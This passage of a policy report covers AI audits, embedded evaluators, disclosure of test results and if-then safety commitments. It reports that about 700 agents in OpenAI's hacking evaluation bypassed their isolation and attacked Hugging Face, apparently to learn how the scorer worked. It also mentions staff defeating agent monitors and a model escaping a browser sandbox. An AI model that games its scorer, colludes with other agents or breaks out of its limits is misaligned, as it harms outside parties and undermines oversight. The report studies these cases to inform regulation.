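| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of one system, plus limited internal information | Any intentional concealment, and abilities that take great skill to draw out | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
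| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision in the company | Extremely sophisticated deception, or tampering with hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little that matters | Perhaps late 2027 |

The last two dates assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

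An AAL-2 audit would help with a developer that picks its most flattering results, because the auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests. It would do much less about a developer set on deception. AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and AAL-2 auditors still assume that nobody is actively misleading them. A regulator that seriously distrusts a developer would need at least AAL-3, where someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors.

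Even a thorough audit goes out of date, because companies constantly adjust their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want reports to list the assumptions behind each conclusion and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments usually happen in the developer's offices, where evaluators can use its systems, question its staff and read its documents. This lets them study dangers that arise before a model is released or that depend on how the company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

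According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR carried out the earliest of these assessments in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR (2026) concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report, though he examined only part of the monitoring system.

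The other early case was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR and Redwood Research, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluation found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

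The investigators took no payment and reported the limits of their work in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did and how they reasoned. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. A regulator would need to know those three things to decide what to require of OpenAI.

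The team could not run the main model involved, and it had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems. It received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The team could not read all of this in six days, so it had other AI agents do much of the analysis. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the team could not rule out that they had sometimes been deceptive.

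OpenAI originally planned to have the investigators on its premises for two days. It then invited them back twice, and both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. A regulator that acted on the findings after two days would have relied on a much poorer account. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

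OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators stated that, apart from the omissions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement helps a regulator distinguish what the team could not examine from what it examined but could not publish.

### What followed the September pledges

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The companies still had to negotiate the terms. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters later reported that Anthropic had become more flexible (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

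On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

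Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. If this works, the evaluator METR will know nearly as much about the risks as Anthropic does. But the reported terms give regulators no access of their own, so regulators would still depend on what METR writes.

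METR has the most generous of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Because a company can suppress an unwelcome finding in one tier but not in another, a regulator should find out which tier an evaluator was in before relying on its report.

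Evaluators also differ in whether developers pay them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. METR takes no payment for such work, but it too depends on a developer's invitation.

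OpenAI has moved more cautiously. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator.

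Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. On that timetable, METR's team at Anthropic would publish its first such report by mid-January 2027. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if that fails.

### Why a checklist of tests can fail

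A regulator with reliable results still has to write a rule that uses them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a rule based only on a model's outputs can keep out every provider that breaks it without driving away any that comply.

Singh and colleagues model a provider that pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets how much it can earn depending on its test results. Each provider has an "evidence distribution", meaning the probability of each possible test result. Ideally, every non-compliant provider would expect to earn no more than the fee and stay out, while every compliant one would expect a profit. They prove that this is achievable if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex.

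The set of non-compliant distributions is convex if any random mixture of two of them is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its own boundary. A rule that requires a score above 60% makes the set closed, because a score of exactly 60% is non-compliant, but a rule that requires at least 60% does not. A licence that is unprofitable at every score below 60% cannot become profitable at exactly 60%.

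A checklist of two tests is often not convex. Suppose the regulator draws a question at random from either a hacking test or a biology test, and a provider must give safe answers to more than 60% of the questions in each:

| Provider | Hacking test | Biology test | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only model A | 90% | 50% | No |
| Uses only model B | 50% | 90% | No |
| Sends each request to A or B at random | 70% | 70% | Yes |

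The mixture complies, although neither of its two models, A and B, does. Suppose the entry fee is 10. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's. If the mixture's expected earnings exceed 10, so do those of at least one of the failing models. The regulator can therefore either admit a provider that breaks the rule or keep out one that obeys it. It might even keep out an honest provider whose single model scores 70% on both tests, because its results look the same as the mixture's.

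Singh and colleagues suggest the cautious alternative of treating every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant. In this example, a model that scores 60% and 100% fails, as does one that scores 100% and 60%. An even mixture of the two scores 80% on both tests and must also fail, so the regulator would have to demand an average above 80%. This would exclude a provider that scored 75% on both tests and easily meets the original checklist. A rule requiring an average above 60% would also be convex, but it would admit model A despite its poor biology score.

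The problem also appeared in a small simulation. A regulator that compared providers with three prohibited distributions one at a time licensed a provider whose distribution was an even mixture of all three. A regulator that tested against every possible mixture did not license that provider.

The theorem is less discouraging if each payment can depend on many independent answers. The regulator could then estimate both scores and distinguish a provider with 70% on each test from one with 90% and 50%, though providers close to both limits would still be hard to classify. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees only outputs. An AAL-2 auditor would check that the models a company submits for testing match those it has deployed, and could notice if the company was switching between two failing models.

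## Should results be published or shown only to the regulator?

METR's staff can now examine much of Anthropic's safety work from the inside, but regulators and the public learn only what METR writes about it. A developer could share its results more widely or more narrowly. This choice affects how much the developer is willing to reveal and what agreements it can reach with a regulator.

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model, with the filters off, can help a trained biologist through a dangerous step in growing a virus. With the filters on, specialists got past them in 2 of 500 attempts. The developer could publish everything, including the questions and the two attacks that worked. It could tell the public that the filters stopped more than 99% of attempts, and give the regulator the rest in a confidential annex. It could show the result only to the regulator. Or it could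 open its files to an independent evaluator, who would report only a conclusion, such as "safe enough to release to vetted laboratories".

No study appears to have compared these arrangements for frontier models. If sharing is voluntary, each side's incentives suggest the following:

| Arrangement | What the developer reveals | How freely the regulator can compromise | Who can check the bargain |
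|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Least, because attackers, rivals and lawyers will read it | Least freely, because critics can set each concession against the result | Anyone with the expertise |
| Public summary, confidential annex | More, with sensitive details in the annex | Fairly freely on details, less so on the main finding | The public in outline, and anyone cleared to read the annex |
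| Regulator only | More still, if it trusts the regulator | Most freely | Only the regulator, unless a court or legislature can see the file |
| Independent evaluator's conclusion | Possibly the most, including internal records | Only within the conclusion | The evaluator can check the facts but may never see the terms |

Developers and regulators can find it harder to compromise when an evaluator shares only its conclusion. If officials hear only that the model is unsafe for general release, they can't tell whether a better filter would be enough or whether they must restrict who uses the model. The evaluator could answer such questions without handing over its evidence, but it would then be helping to shape the agreement.

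### What publication adds

Publication lets outside experts look for mistakes. A biologist might notice that all 500 attempts used the same kind of request, a problem that both the developer and the regulator had missed. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of government testing bodies, recommends as much transparency as is safe. It asks evaluators to report their purpose and method, the version they tested, the uncertainty in the result and any conflicts of interest.

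Published results could also help a regulator compare developers. If one developer claimed that nobody could build a stronger filter, a rival's result might disprove the claim. But published results are often too patchy for this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. 96.5% of results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test.

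Publishing more results of this quality wouldn't help a regulator much. A common format would help, and CAISI has produced a template for evaluation reports. Developers would also have to run the same tests, which a template alone can't ensure.

Publication is also a check on the regulator. Goldstein and Sapra (2013) note in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* that depositors may worry about bank supervisors privately hiding bad news and letting a weak bank keep operating. If supervisors commit to publishing, outsiders can judge both the test and the official response. This matters for CAISI because critics already worry about its closeness to the White House. A legislative committee could review confidential results instead, but only if it had access to the files and staff who understood them.

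### What confidentiality protects

Publishing some details would help attackers. The two successful attacks in the biology example would show others how to get past the filters. This is a reason to withhold the attacks, but usually not the success rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), for instance, published scores for how well models resist such attacks, but withheld the prompts and kept the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Occasionally the finding itself is risky to publish. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns that leaked results could point hostile groups towards research they hadn't thought promising.

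Publication can also spoil a test. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, the model may score well only because it has seen them before. The AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators withhold some questions, and thinks they would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially.

Test questions need to be kept from the developer as well as the public. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a two-sided problem in which evaluators need to protect their tests and developers need to protect their models. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own servers may expose every question. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. A developer could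 also submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version a code that identifies it without revealing its design.

Developers often object that publication would expose trade secrets. Goldstein and Sapra give this little weight as a reason to keep results from the public, because competitors gain what the company loses, so society may lose little or nothing. Their argument is weaker for frontier AI if the competitor that gains has poorer safeguards. The developer also still cares about its own loss, so a regulator that can't legally require the results may have to protect trade secrets to get them.

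Developers withhold bad results because they fear consequences such as lawsuits and stricter rules, and these fears are strongest when the results would be published. Confidential sharing removes only some of them, since the regulator can still act on a bad result.

Public attention can also make officials less willing to compromise. In the earlier example of a single demand, the regulator would get 10 from a proceeding against a low-risk developer, and the developer would accept conditions costing it up to 30. Suppose the result is public and officials would be criticized for any settlement, which they count as a loss of 25. They would then need at least 35 from a settlement, which is more than the developer would accept, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

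A reassuring public result could protect officials who agree to mild conditions from criticism. But criticism is useful if officials would otherwise be too lenient with a high-risk developer. The developer and regulator could negotiate in private and then publish the result and the terms together. Officials would still have to defend the deal, but neither side would have to defend every offer publicly. However, outsiders couldn't point out a mistake until the model was already in use.

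### What rivals learn

Other developers also read published results, and what they learn may change how much care they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

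A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

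| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest, but developers have at least some idea of how good their own models are, so it is more useful to compare private knowledge with public knowledge. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability if knowledge is private. If knowledge is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a limit of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by skimping on safety to overtake it.

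If the two capabilities are close, at 1.3 and 1.0, publication raises the risk of disaster from 35% with private knowledge to 70% with public knowledge. If they are far apart, at 1.8 and 0.4, publication lowers the risk from 10% to zero, because the leader knows it has no close rival.

Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on the conditions, including the maximum capability. A higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer when the maximum is 1 but more dangerous when it is 2.

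The result also depends on the best team always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. The race's "decisiveness" determines how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50.

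They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In the case they plotted, public knowledge became the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, so even close rivals take more care.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with two Cold War cases, though these don't test their model. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the Sputnik launch in 1957 publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was further ahead in space than American leaders had thought, which led them to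 speed up their own programme.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option. This casts some doubt on the idea that a large, visible gap makes a race safer, since the team that is behind may take more risks instead of giving up.

Neither model fits frontier AI closely. Several companies sell competing systems, so a small lead does not win the whole market, although it could become decisive if AI systems greatly sped up the development of their successors. Rivals can also test a released system themselves, so withholding its capability results hides little from them. Secrecy matters more for unreleased systems. Both models also cover only knowledge of capabilities, but publishing safeguard results might calm a race by showing that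 a competitor isn't neglecting safety. Armstrong and colleagues themselves caution that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to agree on safer behaviour.

### What happened when bank supervisors published

Bank stress tests provide quantitative evidence about publication, though from a very different industry. In these tests, supervisors estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it has enough capital to survive. Ordinary American bank examinations are confidential, but during the financial crisis in 2009, supervisors tested the nineteen largest banks together under the same assumptions and published the results, which showed that ten of them needed more capital.

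Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied whether the banks' share prices moved more than expected around the main announcements. Investors had largely worked out which banks would have gaps, but not how large the gaps would be. Shares in the banks with gaps rose when the results came out, perhaps because investors had feared worse. After allowing for those expectations, the researchers found that banks with larger gaps had lower returns, so investors had learned something new from the test.

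Officials' plans for using the results also mattered. In February, more than two months before publication, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the government would not use the test as a reason to nationalise banks. The Treasury also explained how banks could get public money if private investors wouldn't fill their capital gaps. Shares in the banks with gaps rose, and the cost of insuring their debt fell sharply. After the results came out, nine of the ten banks raised the capital they needed privately, according to Schneider, Strahan and Yang in *Bank Stress Testing*. Banks could bear a bad result more easily because they knew what would follow and had a way to fix the problem.

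*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) concludes that the test helped end the panic if a lack of information had caused it. The government was also guaranteeing debts and putting money into banks, so share prices alone can't show how much publication contributed. The narrower finding that published tests inform investors has better support. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found that investors valued later stress tests partly as evidence of how resilient banks were.

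Publishing results can do harm even when every result is correct. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models banks that insure one another against bad luck. Suppose a regulator estimates that four banks' assets are worth 1.4, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7, and that a bank suffers an extra loss if its assets fall below 1. If nobody knows which bank is which, the banks can trade their uncertain assets for a fixed value equal to the average, 1.05, so all four avoid the loss. If the regulator publishes every estimate, the two weak banks can no longer get this protection.

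In a crisis, secrecy can fail too. If four banks' estimated strengths are 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.9, below the 1.0 needed, so pooling protects none of them. If the regulator reveals only which bank is weakest, the other three average exactly 1.0 and can protect one another. Full publication would leave the bank at 0.8 unprotected as well. This example assumes that banks don't know their own strength. When they do, Goldstein and Sapra explain, the regulator must disclose more to persuade strong banks to take part.

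AI developers have no similar market for insuring one another, so this drawback of publication hardly applies to them. They also have no depositors who might all withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Goldstein and Sapra describe another drawback that does apply to AI developers, that managers may make poor decisions to pass a published test. A developer might train its model to refuse the requests in a well-known test while neglecting less familiar dangers.

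In other respects, publication is riskier or less useful for AI than for banks. Details of a weak filter can help an attacker, whereas knowing a bank's capital gap doesn't help anyone steal from it. Investors have a reason to penalise a weak bank because they lose money if it fails. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders, and a high hacking score might even attract customers. The bank test also measured shortfalls in dollars, which banks could fill with new capital, but a developer may not know how to remove a dangerous ability.

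### What government testers publish and share

UK AISI has published some detailed results, including how often two versions of Anthropic's Mythos completed a simulated attack. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and it could meet all the stated aims of its testing agreements without publishing anything.

The AAIMES Network recommends deciding what to share based on the audience. The public would get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer might get a full account of the weaknesses so it could fix them. This guidance is for evaluators in general and does not give regulators a right to see results.

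Government testers also share information with one another. When the network first met in 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, its members committed to sharing results from their own countries' evaluations "as appropriate". In early 2025, Thurnherr proposed how the British and American institutes might interpret this. They would share testing standards and definitions of incidents by default, and decide case by case whether to share results for models already on the market. Before a release, they would not normally share results with the whole network, but might share them with a trusted ally.

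Thurnherr is cautious mainly because developers may stop giving the institutes information if it spreads too widely, at least where no law compels them to. But under this proposal, most countries would receive results only after a model's release, too late to negotiate the conditions for it. Even close allies cannot count on early access, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

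## Can an agreement depend on results that are not yet known?

A developer and a regulator can negotiate before the results are known. In the house sale, suppose the seller believes she has cured the damp cellar and the buyer doubts it. The disagreement could end the sale, or they could agree that she will pay for a £10,000 pump if the cellar floods in the first winter. The sale then goes ahead because she expects to pay nothing and he expects a free pump.

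Parties can make a contingent agreement, in which their duties depend on a later event. Kray, Lind and Thompson describe it as a bet that makes use of negotiators' different expectations about the future. Businesses routinely make such bets, as when they tie a chief executive's pay to the share price. Proposing a bet can also expose a bluff. For example, a house seller who says the cellar no longer floods, but knows that it does, would probably refuse to promise to pay for a pump if it floods again.

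In AI, such agreements usually take the form of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky thinks this could appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will come. Those who expect it soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never think they have agreed to little more than running some tests.

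### A bet on a dangerous capability

In this invented example, a regulator wants a safeguard that would leave the developer worse off by 100. The regulator would gain 160 from it if the next model turns out to have a dangerous hacking ability, and nothing otherwise. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model will have this ability, while the regulator thinks the chance is 50%. The regulator can offer concessions in return for the safeguard, such as a quicker review of another model. The developer gains as much from each concession as the regulator loses.

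If the developer had to install the safeguard regardless of the test result, it would want concessions worth at least 100. The regulator expects a benefit of only 80 from the safeguard (half of 160), so it would offer no more than 80 and they would not agree. If the developer had to install the safeguard only when a test found the ability, it would expect a cost of 5. The regulator would still expect a benefit of 80, so any concession worth between 5 and 80 would suit both.

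| Duty | Chance, according to developer | Chance, according to regulator | Expected cost to developer | Expected value to regulator | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 5% | 50% | 100 | 80 | −20 (no deal) |
| Conditional | 5% | 50% | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| Conditional | 50% | 50% | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Conditional | 5% | 5% | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Conditional | 50% | 5% | 50 | 8 | −42 (no deal) |

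Suppose early results persuade both sides that the chance is 50%. A deal is still possible, but the joint gain falls from 75 to 30. Much of the original gain existed only because the two sides disagreed, and they couldn't both have been right. Sharing the results may also undo terms that were nearly settled, because a developer that would have accepted a concession of 40 now needs at least 50.

Sharing has a different effect if the developer already knows the true chance from its own tests. Suppose the regulator knows only that every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and it offers a concession of 40. Developers accept only if their chance is below 40%. Their average chance is 20%, so the duty is worth 32 to the regulator, less than the 40 it conceded. Any other offer also loses, so the regulator offers nothing. If a developer showed that its chance was 50%, the regulator could safely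 offer between 50 and 80. Sharing results therefore reduces the joint gain when the two sides honestly disagree, but it can make a deal possible when one side is hiding what it knows.

The regulator could also make its own concession conditional, giving the developer something worth 130 only if the test finds the dangerous ability and the developer installs the safeguard. In that case, both sides are 30 better off. If the test doesn't find the ability, neither side gives up anything. They can therefore sign the agreement however likely each thinks it is that the test will find the ability. However, a real regulator may have little of that value to offer, and one that can impose the safeguard by law has less reason to offer anything.

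### Writing the trigger

A conditional duty is only as good as its wording. These invented terms cover the main choices for an agreement about hacking:

| Choice | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Threshold | With its filters off and no human help, the model takes over a fully updated test network at least once in 20 attempts |
| Named test | A network that the testers build for this purpose and keep secret |
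| Tester | A government institute, with 20 working days and help from the developer's engineers |
| Deadline | 30 days before release, then every six months |
| Required response | Only vetted defenders may use the model's advanced hacking functions |
| Obsolete test | An agreed panel chooses a harder one, and the response applies until it does |

The threshold is hard to write because the danger is often impossible to test directly. Karnofsky's example is a model advising someone who has a college education but no specialist experience, and who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or written questions about biology.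 Because these are easier than the real task, a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either.

Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when the model seems close to the threshold in tests. The buffer protects the regulator against a test that underestimates the model, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If the buffer raised the developer's estimate of the chance of triggering the duty from 5% to 20%, the expected cost would rise from 5 to 20. A threshold within the test's margin of error would also lead to arguments over every borderline score.

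Thresholds for behaviour are harder to agree on than thresholds for skill. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht imagines people trying to define how much scheming should keep a model off the internet. Safety advocates would say a model had crossed the threshold as soon as testers got it to scheme, and critics would dismiss the test as a toy example in which someone had asked the model to misbehave. The parties can avoid some of this dispute by writing the test conditions into the threshold, including the instructions the model receives and the tools it may use.

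Naming a test in an agreement makes the developer's duty predictable, but tests go out of date. Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a duty to argue that each model was far enough from the threshold, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new duty was more flexible, but an outsider can check a score more easily than an argument. An agreement that named both a test and a panel that can replace it would keep some of both advantages. If the safeguard stays in place until the panel decides, the developer also has a reason to help find a replacement.

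Deadlines can conflict with good testing. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It had also finished one round of testing three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because rushing had lowered the quality of the tests. Both the deadline and the extension were reasonable, but a regulator would want to agree to such a change in advance and to specify what happens if the developer misses the new deadline. For example, the safeguards could apply as if the model had crossed the threshold.

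The required response can be a particular measure, such as restricted access, or a standard, such as filters that specialists cannot get past in 100 hours. A standard lets the developer find a cheaper method, but someone has to judge whether that method works. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend pairing each measurable risk threshold with a measurable threshold for the safeguards. They scored the published risk policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including this pairing. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. The scores involve some judgement and measure only what companies wrote, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. A policy that combined the best existing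 commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could promise considerably more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

### When the trigger comes close

In the worked example, the developer signed because it expected the duty to cost 5. Suppose its own tests later suggest a 90% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. It now expects the duty to cost 90, and if it received its concession when it signed, it has nothing more to gain from the agreement. It might argue that the threshold was badly drawn, postpone the official test until after the launch, or press for an easier test. The regulator can weaken the incentive to avoid the duty by withholding the concession until the developer has taken the test and complied.

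Changing the terms can benefit both sides. If the safeguard turned out to cost the developer 200 and was still worth only 160 to the regulator, both would gain by replacing it with another concession worth 180 to the regulator. A contract allows this only if both agree. But the best-known if-then commitments in AI are company policies, which the company can change alone.

Anthropic has done so. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

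- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months. It turned many of the stricter measures it had planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry.

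Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later models. It also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would determine the pace of AI development.

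The new promises are also conditional, but they depend partly on rivals. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Shared evaluation results could supply some of that information. If developers could see credible evidence about each other's models and safeguards, Anthropic would find it harder to say it didn't know whether its promise to delay applied.

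The timing of some changes fits the incentive to renegotiate. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the threshold for a further safety duty, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, doubling the pace of AI progress. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered.

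Anthropic had other reasons for both changes. It said that the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the relevant risks. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so its timing may have had little to do with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report on that model, although it had decided the model was below the threshold.

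The old policy did push Anthropic to develop better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and the company switched them on in 2025 without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could manage the burden of those filters, but it expected a pause to be far more burdensome and withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. A regulator that wants a trigger to remain in force should therefore consider how burdensome the required response would be when it applies, and not only how unlikely the trigger seems when the developer signs.

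Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that requiring a strict response can also bias the test. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave the company a reason to avoid that finding. They first viewed the new version rather negatively, but came to prefer honesty about what the company would do to a promise it would probably break. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

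### OpenAI's decision on Astra

A developer did act on a trigger in September 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

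On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level. The evidence shows how quickly a test named in an agreement can become obsolete. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. In that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. With an agreement that named only ExploitBench, regulators could have flagged Astra but could not have distinguished it from an even more dangerous successor.

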